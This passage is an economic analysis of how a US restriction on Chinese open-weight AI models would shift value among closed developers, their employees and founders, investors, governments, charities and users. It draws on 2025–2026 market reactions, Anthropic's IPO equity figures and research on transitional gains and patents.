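Share prices can help check some of these predictions because they move when investors change their minds about future profits. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the market's reactions to two Chinese releases. DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model on mathematics and science and cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on computing to train the model, excluding earlier research, though outside analysts later questioned its figures. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, at $15 per million output tokens, which was half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but far above the prices of the cheapest competitors.

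The figures are changes in closing price from the first day of each window to the last. Investors took several days to react to R1, so the first window runs from a Friday to the following Monday, which is one day of trading. The second covers two days.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Indices** | | |
| World semiconductors | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| SOX (American-listed chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
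| World technology | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| **American companies** | | |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (pre-IPO futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-IPO futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
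| **Chinese companies** | | |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga argues that R1 changed investors' view of how much computing AI needs, so they sold chip makers. Kimi K3 was expensive to run, so it gave investors no similar reason to sell them. It added another very good model to the market, and the companies that suffered most were its closest competitors. GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model until then, and MiniMax's M3 was the only one that could take images and video directly. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also make open models, but they have large businesses that can profit from cheap AI, and they lost little or nothing.

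Zhipu was worth HK$515 billion after its shares fell on July 17, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). The 28.5% drop that day erased about HK$205 billion (about US$26 billion). Moonshot was reportedly planning to list at a valuation of around US$30 billion. That looks like a transfer from one open developer's owners to another's, although some of Moonshot's value predated the release.

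More surprisingly, Anthropic's futures fell by less than the Nasdaq 100, and OpenAI's fell by only about two percentage points more. These futures are bets on the companies' value, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, and Taboga warns that thin trading may make their prices unreliable. If the prices are reliable, they suggest that a strong new open model did little damage to the closed developers that a ban is supposed to help.

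#### Other news in the same days

Taboga doesn't treat any of these figures as the effect of a release. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July, investors were also reassessing chip makers, and fighting between the United States and Iran had intensified. Such news can hide an effect or exaggerate it, so the damage from a release could be larger or smaller than the falls.

Taboga doesn't list every disturbance. Alphabet fell nearly 4.5% on July 16 after reports that Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) says that this pulled Meta, Nvidia and Amazon down too. The delay probably explains about two-thirds of Alphabet's fall over the two days. In Hong Kong, early investors in Zhipu and MiniMax had just become free to sell their shares. Chan's *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong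 Kong market as lock-ups end* (2026) reported on July 7 that shares worth US$11.5 billion were about to reach the market as a wave of lock-ups expired.

General market weakness can't explain most of Zhipu's loss. On July 17 Hong Kong's technology index fell 4.4% and Tencent 4.6%, according to 金融界's *港股收评* (2026), while Zhipu fell more than six times as far. This is decent support for the idea that open developers compete most directly with each other, but the evidence on American companies is much weaker.

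Nvidia's later results suggest that investors were wrong about R1, or at least early. Nvidia took in $44 billion between February and April 2025, and $82 billion over the same three months of 2026. Even if a cheaper model needs half as much computing per task, demand for chips rises if people run more than twice as many tasks. Taboga thinks this happened. Closed developers' spending on training must also have contributed, so the growth doesn't prove that open models are good for Nvidia.

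### From a release to a restriction

A ban would not necessarily reverse the changes in the table and lift Nvidia by 17% and Zhipu's surviving competitors by a third. R1 hurt Nvidia because it seemed to show that training could cost less, and engineers would still know how to do that under a ban. A release also reaches users worldwide, whereas an American ban would leave users elsewhere free to continue. However, the table may understate the effect of a ban in one respect, because each of these releases added one model and a ban could remove dozens.

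A deeper problem is that prices respond only to surprises. By July 2026, investors had watched Chinese developers release strong open models for eighteen months and surely expected more. Anthropic's small loss could mean that open models barely affect its profits, in which case a ban would be worth little to its owners. Or investors could have already lowered their valuation of the company because of open models and learned nothing new from Kimi K3, in which case a ban could be worth a great deal. The price reaction to an unexpected restriction would distinguish these explanations, but the reaction to another release would not.

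A restriction would affect share prices gradually, as investors came to expect it. Suppose a closed developer is worth $900 billion without a ban and $990 billion with one. When investors first learn that there is a 20% chance of a ban, the company's value rises by a fifth of the difference, to $918 billion. If the ban then becomes law, the value rises by the remaining $72 billion. Economists call this capitalisation. A share's price includes a future gain as soon as investors expect it, so the gain goes to whoever owns the share at that moment. Someone who buys shares at the $990 billion valuation gets no windfall, because the price already includes the ban's full benefit.

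### The ban reports of July 2026

The closest thing to a direct test came on July 20, when Axios reported that officials were again considering ways to limit American access to Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* (2026) presented this as a possible benefit to OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors took the threat seriously, Chinese developers' shares should have fallen.

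Zhipu's shares rose almost 37% and MiniMax's more than 15% on July 21, the first full day of trading in Hong Kong after the report, according to 东方财富网's *港股收评* (2026). These gains do not prove that a ban would be harmless to the two companies. Part of Zhipu's gain was a recovery, since its shares had closed at HK$1,107 on July 17 and then dropped below HK$1,000. Chinese chip makers also rose sharply that day, with Hua Hong up more than 18%. The broker Huatai Securities, quoted in 曾's *港股速报* (2026), attributed the Hong Kong market's recent recovery more to money moving between markets than to companies' prospects.

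The news was also ambiguous. According to the summary of the Axios report in ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were considering procurement rules, regulatory pressure and security warnings that would discourage the use of Chinese models without prohibiting it. Investors who had feared a complete ban might have been relieved. Later on July 21, after the Hong Kong market had closed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a harsher threat, saying that the United States could impose sanctions over the alleged theft of American models, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026).

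These shares are in any case too volatile for such a simple test to detect the 2% change in the capitalisation example. A week later, Zhipu fell 18.5% and MiniMax 9.9% in a single morning, according to 界面新闻's *AI概念股观察｜7月28日早盘港股大模型股普跌，调整期更考验商业化兑现* (2026).

A better test would use the Anthropic and OpenAI futures in the hours around the July 20 report, which Taboga did not examine. An analyst would estimate how these prices normally move with the wider market, subtract that movement, and check whether the remainder was larger than on an ordinary day. Even this might not give a clear answer, because American markets were unsettled too. Associated Press' *World shares are mixed and South Korea's Kospi drops 4.5%* (2026) describes investors around the world selling AI shares that Monday.

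## How employee equity divides a company's gain

When a company becomes more valuable, its owners gain, and employees own a large part of the leading AI companies. A ban on open weights could therefore make an engineer at one of these companies richer, even if she never asked for it. How much she gains depends on what kind of equity she has, when she received it and whether she has already sold it.

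### Options, share units and tender offers

A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, normally the share's value on the day of the grant. If the exercise price is $10 and the share rises to $25, the employee can pay $10 for a share worth $25. If the share falls to $8, the option is worth nothing for now. A share unit is a promise to give the employee a free share later, so it would be worth $25 in the first case and $8 in the second.

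Both kinds usually vest, meaning that employees earn them by staying at the company. If an employee's 4,000 units vest evenly over four years and they leave after two, they keep 2,000 and forfeit the rest. Competition for staff has weakened these conditions. According to Quartz, OpenAI has dropped its rule that new employees wait six months before any of their awards vest.

Companies generally create new shares to pay their staff, which dilutes the other shareholders. If a company with 1,000 shares issues 50 more to employees, the stake of an investor with 100 shares falls from 10% to about 9.5%. In *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, Fore (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. That comes to about $6 billion, or 46.2% of revenue. The average for 18 technology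 companies in the year before they went public was about 6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, which notes that OpenAI's figures are projections. But at the $830 billion valuation that Fore gives, $6 billion of new shares would dilute the other owners by only about 0.7%.

Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange, and they may owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it. Some companies therefore buy shares back from staff or organise tender offers, in which investors buy them. OpenAI had held at least eight such sales in five years by June 2026, and its employees received more than $9 billion, according to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*. The total was about $14 billion including Anthropic's sales and those by early investors.

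Employees who sell their shares also give up later gains. Anthropic first bought back employees' shares in May 2025, after investors valued the company at $58 billion. Eighteen months later it was worth about $1.4 trillion. Staff who sold everything in 2025 would get nothing from a restriction that raised the share price further.

### Anthropic's employees after the IPO

Anthropic completed its IPO on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The final prospectus lists 1.027 billion share units and options on 1.774 billion shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values these at $232.5 billion at the offer price. Employees would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options, and none of the share units had vested.

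Other published figures differ mainly because they use different dates and count different people. Option holders had a paper gain of $119 billion on September 30, of which $73 billion had vested, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (2026). Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, values options and share units together at over $270 billion, using the first day's closing price of $97.17. According to the headline of Fore (2026), *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, staff gained $430 billion "overnight", though most of this wealth existed well before the shares began trading. The $430 billion may include the seven founders, who each own about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark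 Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Adding their shares to the employees' holdings at the closing price gives almost exactly $430 billion after exercise costs.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion by the broader count in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Employees' options and units therefore come to about 16% of the company, and the founders' shares to about 10%. The 16% figure is probably a little low because it leaves out shares that employees already own outright.

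Employees have much less control than a 16% stake might suggest. Under Anthropic's registration statement, staff other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters and has no economic rights. A single Class F share, held by a company the founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, elects a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Staff votes could therefore matter in a dispute between the founders and the trust, but they would not let employees decide by themselves whether Anthropic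 supports a restriction on open weights.

### From higher profit to employees' shares

In the earlier example with one closed seller, a ban on the open model raises the seller's profit by $122.50 a month and costs users $218.75. If employees hold 26% of the seller, they get $31.85 of the gain and the other owners get $90.65. For every dollar that users lose, employees gain about 15 cents and other owners about 41 cents. The remaining 44 cents is deadweight loss.

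The 26% is an assumption, but it is close to the combined stake of Anthropic's employees and founders. Counting employees and founders separately changes the result considerably. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). If the seller in the example had the same owners as Anthropic, they would divide the gain roughly as follows.

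| Owner | Approximate stake | Part of the $122.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees other than founders | 16% | $19.60 |
| The seven founders | 10% | $12.30 |
| Amazon and Google | 29% | $35.50 |
| Everyone else | 45% | $55.10 |

Unless the company paid dividends, employees would receive this gain through the share price, not as monthly income. If a restriction raised Anthropic's share price by 1% from the $83 offer, employees' options and units would gain about $2.3 billion, an average of roughly $440,000 for each of the 5,300 employees. Few would receive the average, because holdings differ enormously depending on when people were hired.

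Much of this equity will stay with employees for some time. Employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and can sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for fiscal 2026. If a ban suddenly became likely next spring, they would still own more than half of what they held at the IPO, and would gain in proportion to those remaining shares.

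### Why the date of hiring matters

Companies usually set a grant's value in dollars and divide it by the share price to get the number of share units, so an employee hired after the price has risen gets fewer units. If the developer in the earlier capitalisation example has 9 billion shares, their price rises from $100 to $102 when investors see a 20% chance of a ban, and to $110 once the ban is law. The table shows three employees who each receive units worth $1 million, assuming that nothing else moves the price and that a later repeal comes as a surprise.

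| When hired | Share price | Units granted | Value once the ban is law | Value if the ban is later repealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any talk of a ban | $100 | 10,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| When a ban has a 20% chance | $102 | 9,804 | $1,078,000 | $980,000 |
| After the ban becomes law | $110 | 9,091 | $1,000,000 | $909,000 |

The first employee gains $100,000, while the third, who does the same job under the same law, gains nothing. The first employee gains even if none of her units have vested, because the company set the number of units when it hired her. She has to stay until they vest to collect the money, and the company might recover part of it by making her next grant smaller.

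Differences at a real company can be far larger. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four-fifths of its September 2026 workforce joined after 2024. The options that employees held at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. A grant on $100,000 worth of shares would cover about 192,000 shares at that price, but only about 1,400 at $70, the bottom of the planned IPO range. A $1 rise in the share price would then be worth about $192,000 to an employee with the early grant and $1,400 to one with the recent grant. Andrew Benson, whose company Hill runs a market in private shares, told Reuters that early employees in very junior roles should do better than people who took very senior jobs just before the IPO.

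### The transitional gains trap

The third employee in the table gained nothing from the ban but would lose about $91,000 if Congress repealed it. The economist Gordon Tullock described this situation in general terms in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). He tried to explain why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He argued that such a programme enriches those who are there when it begins, and that their gain then becomes part of the price everyone else pays to enter.

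For example, suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and each licence lets its owner earn an extra $10,000 a year. If investors elsewhere earn 5%, a driver will pay up to $200,000 for a licence, and that money goes to whoever owned it when the limit began. The new driver's extra $10,000 a year is only an ordinary return on her $200,000. If the city then abolishes the limit, she loses the $200,000 even though she never had a windfall, so she has a strong reason to fight the reform, although passengers would benefit from more taxis. *The transitional gains trap* (Carden and Moore, 2025) presents this as the reason beneficiaries defend privileges that now earn them only an ordinary return, and as part of why inefficient institutions last.

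*Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) describes how the rents in such cases become part of the price of an asset that people must own to receive them. Under a ban on open weights, shares in a closed developer would be such an asset, so the trap would extend beyond the company's staff. If the ban were repealed, an early employee who had sold at $110 would keep her gain, and the pension fund that bought her shares would bear the loss. In the one-seller example, users would gain more from repeal than the owners would lose, so they could in principle compensate every owner and still be better off, but there is no practical way to collect the money from them.

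The trap would be weaker for AI shares than for taxi licences. A taxi licence is worthless without the limit on taxis, whereas the developer's shares would fall only from $110 to $100 if the ban were repealed. Investors may also doubt that the ban will last. If they see a 30% chance of early repeal, the price after the ban is $107 instead of $110. People who buy at $107 lose $7 a share if the ban is repealed early, rather than $10, and the $3 they gain if it survives compensates them for that risk.

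### Equity as pay and as risk

At least some of what employees earn from their shares replaces salary they gave up, rather than being a gift from the other owners. Suppose an engineer who could earn $600,000 a year in cash elsewhere joins a closed developer for a $250,000 salary and $350,000 in share units. If an unexpected ban then raises the units' value by 10%, her windfall is only the $35,000 increase. If she and the company had both expected the ban when they negotiated, the share price would already have included its effect and she would have received fewer units. So the $31.85 in the one-seller example is a windfall only to the extent that employees did not pay for it in advance through lower salaries.

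Equity is also a risky way to save. An employee's salary and most of her wealth can depend on the same company, while a diversified investor might have only 1% of her savings in it. If a strong free model cut the company's value by 40%, the investor would lose 0.4% of her savings. An employee with $2 million of unvested units would lose $800,000 on paper. If the company then dismissed her, she would normally lose the remaining $1.2 million.

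Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron interviewed, thinks Anthropic's future could depend on whether Chinese rivals become a "structural threat" to the company and its valuation. A ban on Chinese open models would partly protect Anthropic's staff from that threat in the American market. Staff may value this protection more than Amazon does, because Amazon has other businesses. Employees can reduce their risk by selling shares, but only as fast as vesting and the sale limits allow.

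### What patents reveal about workers' share

Workers can also benefit from a company's rents through higher pay. There is no direct evidence of how this would work under a ban on open weights, but there is good evidence about patents, which also use the law to exclude rivals. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) linked American patent applications from roughly 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of companies and their workers. Among companies applying for their first patent, it compared those that the patent office initially allowed with those initially rejected, within the same year and area of technology. The two groups were similar beforehand in both levels and trends, so later differences probably came from the decision.

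Most patents are worth little, so the study also predicted the value of each application. It based the predictions on the characteristics of the application and applicant, using earlier estimates of how the stock market reacts when a listed company receives a patent. The companies in the sample were mostly small. Allowing an application with a low predicted value had no detectable effect on the company or its workers. Allowing one from the most valuable fifth raised the company's surplus (employees' earnings plus profits before interest, taxes and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee a year. Average earnings rose by about $3,700, or roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

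Employees who had been with the company in the year it applied did much better than the average. Their earnings rose by about $7,800 a year, or 11%, which is 61 cents for each extra dollar of surplus per employee. Without inventors, the figure is still 48 cents. The gains went mainly to men and to people in the top half of the company's pay scale, and company officers did particularly well. Starting pay for new employees did not change. Kline and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cost of replacing experienced staff, which they put at about a year of a new employee's earnings. The groups whose pay rose most also became the most likely to stay.

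In the one-seller example, employees would get $36.75 in higher pay if they received 30 cents of each dollar the company gained. If they also owned 26% of the company, they would receive $22.30 of the remaining $85.75, bringing their total to about $59, or 48% of the gain. That 48% is probably too high for an AI developer. Employees with valuable unvested shares already have a strong reason to stay, so the company has less need to raise their pay.

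The comparison with patents is imperfect in other ways. The median company in the study had 17 employees when it applied for a patent. A patent protects something the company invented, and the people who would be costly to replace are often those who understand the invention. A ban removes other companies' products, which may not make any particular employee harder to replace. The study also measured earnings from tax records, which do not capture gains on shares that employees still hold.

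Workers could also get a larger share of the gain from a ban than from a patent. A ban would help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at once, and all of them recruit from the same small group of researchers, whereas a patent helps one company and gives its competitors no new reason to offer its engineers more. The three companies might spend some of their gain on higher pay to compete for researchers, which could benefit new employees as well. But companies that lost from the ban would dismiss engineers, which would hold pay down, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

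### Staff at the companies that lose

A ban on Chinese models would hurt employees who own equity in Chinese open developers, American hosts or start-ups built on cheap open models, as it would other shareholders. At a company as large and varied as Alibaba, other news would usually affect the share price more than the ban would.

Start-up employees could lose a larger fraction of their equity's value than investors do. When a start-up is sold, its investors commonly have the right to take their money back before anyone else is paid. Suppose investors put in $40 million for half of a start-up, and its founders and staff own the other half. If a buyer pays $100 million, each side gets $50 million. If a ban raises the start-up's costs and the best offer falls to $45 million, the investors take back their $40 million and leave $5 million for the founders and staff. The company's value has then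 fallen by 55%, the investors' payout by 20%, and the payout to founders and staff by 90%.

Options make the loss worse for recent employees. Someone who joined when the shares were worth $4 has options with an exercise price of $4. If the ban cuts the share price to $3, her options are worth nothing unless the price rises back above $4. Anthropic's options have an average exercise price of $2.91, and the offer price is $83, so most of them would keep some value even after a very large fall in the price.

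Good engineers from a failed host or start-up could probably find work at a closed developer, but they would forfeit their unvested equity, and the price of their new grants would already reflect the ban's benefit to that developer. Staff in sales or customer support may have more trouble finding an equivalent job.

Employee shareholders as a whole would therefore not necessarily gain from a ban. In the one-seller example, the closed developer's employees gain $31.85 and users lose $218.75. If all the users are businesses that can't pass this loss on to customers, and their employees own 5% of them, those employees lose about $11, so employee shareholders as a group still gain. If they own more than about 14.6%, they lose more than the closed developer's employees gain. Employees rarely own that much of a large company, but many start-ups set aside between 10% and 20% of their shares for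 staff.

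## Whether employee equity shares the gain with the public

A defender of restriction could point to all this employee equity as proof that a ban would enrich ordinary people as well as investors. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Restricting open weights makes closed developers more valuable.
2. Employees own a large part of those companies.
3. Employees are members of the public.
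4. The public therefore shares the gain.

The first premise is probably true of a ban on Chinese models, but less clearly true of an approval rule that could also delay closed developers' releases. The second is true of Anthropic, where employees hold about 16% of the equity and the founders another 10%. It is much less true of Google, where outside investors own most of the shares.

The third premise, that employees with equity are members of the public, is true but does little to support the conclusion. If a city overpays the mayor's brother to mow its parks, that money also goes to a member of the public. Whether the public shares in the gain depends on how many people gain and how much everyone else loses.

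### A few thousand owners

Anthropic has 5,300 employees, about one for every 64,000 Americans. At the IPO price, their options and share units were worth an average of $44 million per employee. The median American household had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances.

Most households probably pay for AI, either through a subscription or by buying from businesses that use it. Yue estimates that a ban on Chinese models would cost the American economy $3 billion to $12 billion a year, which is $23 to $92 for each of about 130 million households, a loss few would notice. A ban that raised Anthropic's share price by 10% would give its employees a one-time gain of about $23 billion, or more than $4 million each. The totals are closer, since the employees' gain equals two to eight years of the households' combined losses, but Yue's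 estimate leaves out any rise in the price of closed models.

In the example with one closed seller, users lose $218.75 a month and the seller gains $122.50. Employees other than founders receive $19.60 of that gain, or 9 cents for each dollar users lose. The gain can reach more of the public only if money moves from the owners to other people.

| Route | Who receives the money | When | Binding? |
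|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on profits and shares | Federal and state governments | As companies earn profits and employees receive or sell shares | Yes |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nonprofits, or groups of people it pays directly | No timetable yet | Partly: the fund has its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | Charities the employees choose | Mostly from spring 2027, with no deadline | Only once an employee has given the shares away |
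| Anthropic founders' pledges | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Health research and other causes | Now, but slowly | It owns its stake but can choose how fast to spend |
| Pension and index funds | Savers | When they sell or retire | Yes |

### Taxes

The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits, which would be about $25.70 of the seller's extra $122.50. Employees would own 16% of the remainder, or $15.50. At the top federal and Californian rates, income tax on share units would take about half of that, or $7.70. Governments would collect about $33 in total, or 15% of what users lose.

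However, the ban changes the taxes that users pay. If the users are all businesses that can't pass the cost on, their taxable profits fall by $218.75 and they pay about $46 less tax, which leaves governments about $12 worse off overall. If the users are households, governments keep the whole $33, because nobody pays tax on consumer surplus.

California collects a lot of income tax on share pay. Ten large technology companies withhold about $14 billion a year for the state on this pay, 13% of all state income tax withholding, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). That figure excludes Anthropic, whose IPO added roughly $1 billion in November alone, by the same office's estimate (cited in Sisney, *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*, 2026). These sums reflect the companies' whole value, and a ban would add only a little to them. If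 a ban raised the value of Anthropic employees' options and stock units by 1%, California would eventually collect up to about $300 million more.

*California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three things that could shrink the state's revenue: share units that vest without waiting for an IPO, tender offers, and borrowing against shares instead of selling them. The first two mostly make the tax due earlier. Borrowing can avoid tax on later gains altogether, because US law exempts those gains from income tax if the owner keeps the shares until death.

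Revenue that depends on share prices can also disappear. Yu (2026) reports in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* that California's annual deficit could reach $35 billion by 2028–29 if the AI boom ends abruptly in 2027. People who rely on state services would then share the loss.

### Anthropic's charitable pledges

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. About half its staff take part in a donation programme. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee is long-serving and one if not. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged $23 billion and the company's match would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. The seven founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the IPO price.

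Together these commitments cover nearly 18% of the company. If the seller in the example had made the same ones, charity would eventually receive $21.70 of its $122.50 gain, with $6.10 coming through the fund, $5.80 through employees and the match, and $9.80 through the founders. Users would therefore lose about $10 for every dollar that charity received. The tax calculation has already counted some of this money, because donors can usually deduct gifts of shares.

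Other shareholders pay for the match because the new shares dilute theirs, a cost Weinberg describes in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Some of these shareholders are savers with pension funds. The match supplies about 70% of the programme's money, according to TechCrunch's figures.

Most of the money will take time to arrive. The limits on selling shares after the IPO also prevent many employees from donating most of their shares until spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Employees can then put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor can't take the shares back, but there is no deadline for them to reach a working charity. Anthropic has not announced when the Public Benefit Fund will start paying out. The founders' promises are the least certain,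 since Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Anthropic's founders would keep their control even if they fully honoured their 80% giving pledges. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that each can help decide how the founders' controlling share votes while keeping only 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the IPO.

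Anthropic's legal form does not require it to pay the public either. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty.

The donors also choose the causes. Many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good, and Woo reports in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that wild animals could be among the beneficiaries. Donations to such causes would not help a start-up that had lost access to a cheap open-weight model.

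Donations to poor people could still justify the transfer without repaying the users, because a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists often assume that doubling a person's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. Then a dollar is worth 100 times as much to a family living on $700 a year as to one living on $70,000. If the users are as well off as the second family, giving $2.20 to the first would outweigh the users' $218.75 loss. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to expand in case such donations arrive.

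This is a strong argument for giving shares away, but it adds little support for a ban. Anthropic's founders and staff can already give away enormous sums without one, and a ban would be an expensive way to raise more. It would also let the people who gained from it decide how much compensation to pay and for what purpose.

### The OpenAI Foundation

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, owned about 26% of OpenAI in October 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). By the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. If it owned 26% of the seller in the example, it would gain $31.85 from the ban. That is more than Anthropic's pledges would provide, and it wouldn't depend on anyone keeping a promise.

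The money has reached the public slowly so far. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little unfair, because it started the year with only about $14 million on hand. Its giving has since accelerated, with $1 billion in grants approved over the past eight months and several hundred million paid out, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be over $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation.

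OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* sets out an initial commitment of $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, part of it for curing diseases. The foundation may need to sell shares to pay for this, which will be easier after OpenAI's IPO, likely in 2027. Some nonprofit leaders doubt the foundation's independence. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition that monitors OpenAI, asks whether the foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

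### Pension and index funds

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, anyone with a pension or an index fund may own some of them. The amounts are small at first because Anthropic sold less than 6% of the company in the IPO, for $81.3 billion. A group of technology companies had agreed to buy $26 billion of those shares, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* (2026). Index funds usually weight a company by the shares that are free to trade, so their holdings will grow as insiders sell. Savers also own a little of Anthropic through their shares in Amazon and Google.

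According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households own roughly 90% of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. In the example, owners other than employees and founders receive $90.60 of the gain. Even if all of that went to American households in those proportions, the poorer half would get about 90 cents. Some traditional pensions would pay retirees nothing extra, because the employer promises a fixed income and keeps any surplus.

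A saver who owns a bit of every company may lose from the ban. If all the users in the example are listed businesses that can't pass on their costs, an index fund gains its portion of the seller's $122.50 and loses the same portion of the users' $218.75. An engineer with most of her wealth in Anthropic bears little of the users' loss.

### What research says about employee ownership

Employee ownership spreads gains more widely in ordinary companies. Many American firms have an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that holds shares for most of the workforce and usually costs the workers nothing. Publix, a supermarket chain with over 250,000 employees, gives shares to cashiers as well as managers. If Anthropic's employee equity were spread across a workforce of that size, the average holding would be about $930,000 instead of $44 million.

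Some evidence also suggests that such plans make companies more productive. *Employee ownership and firm performance* (O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé, 2016) combined 102 samples covering nearly 57,000 firms and found a small positive relationship between the two. *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) found that plans holding less than 5% of a company's shares tended to benefit both workers and investors at firms of moderate size. The effect was weaker at firms with many employees, probably because each worker's effort has little influence on the share price.

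AI developers look promising on that last point because they have few employees, and each one's work can matter a great deal. Equity may well have helped Anthropic recruit the people who built Claude, which would have benefited its customers too.

But this is a reason to pay employees in shares whether or not the government restricts open weights. The research concerns companies whose owners gain by producing more, while a ban raises profits by removing competitors. It also mostly compares workers with investors and barely covers customers who pay higher prices. AI developers have few employees relative to their revenue, so even generous share plans reach few people. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, or more than $6 million for each employee.

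### Reaching people who own no shares

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown interest in sharing the gains more widely. In 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies through a public wealth fund, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned of "wealth concentration that will break society".

A public fund would help the public only if it got its shares free or cheaply. If the government bought them at the market price after investors had learned of the ban, the price would already include the expected gain, and taxpayers would be paying for it. A free 5% stake in the one seller would bring in about $10.10 of its $202.50 monthly profit. The table uses the earlier market examples to show how much the government would have to take to repay users in full.

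| Market after the ban | Users lose | As a share of sellers' extra profit | As a share of sellers' whole profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One closed seller | $218.75 | 179% | 108% |
| Two closed sellers | $140.00 | 140% | 78% |
| Three closed sellers | $92.19 | 128% | 61% |
| One closed seller and a weaker open model | $75.00 | 125% | 54% |

Taxing away the extra profit would never fully compensate users, because part of their loss is deadweight loss, which no one receives as profit. With one seller, even a 100% stake would fall short. A fund that paid everyone equally would also give too much to people who hardly use AI and too little to those who depend on it.

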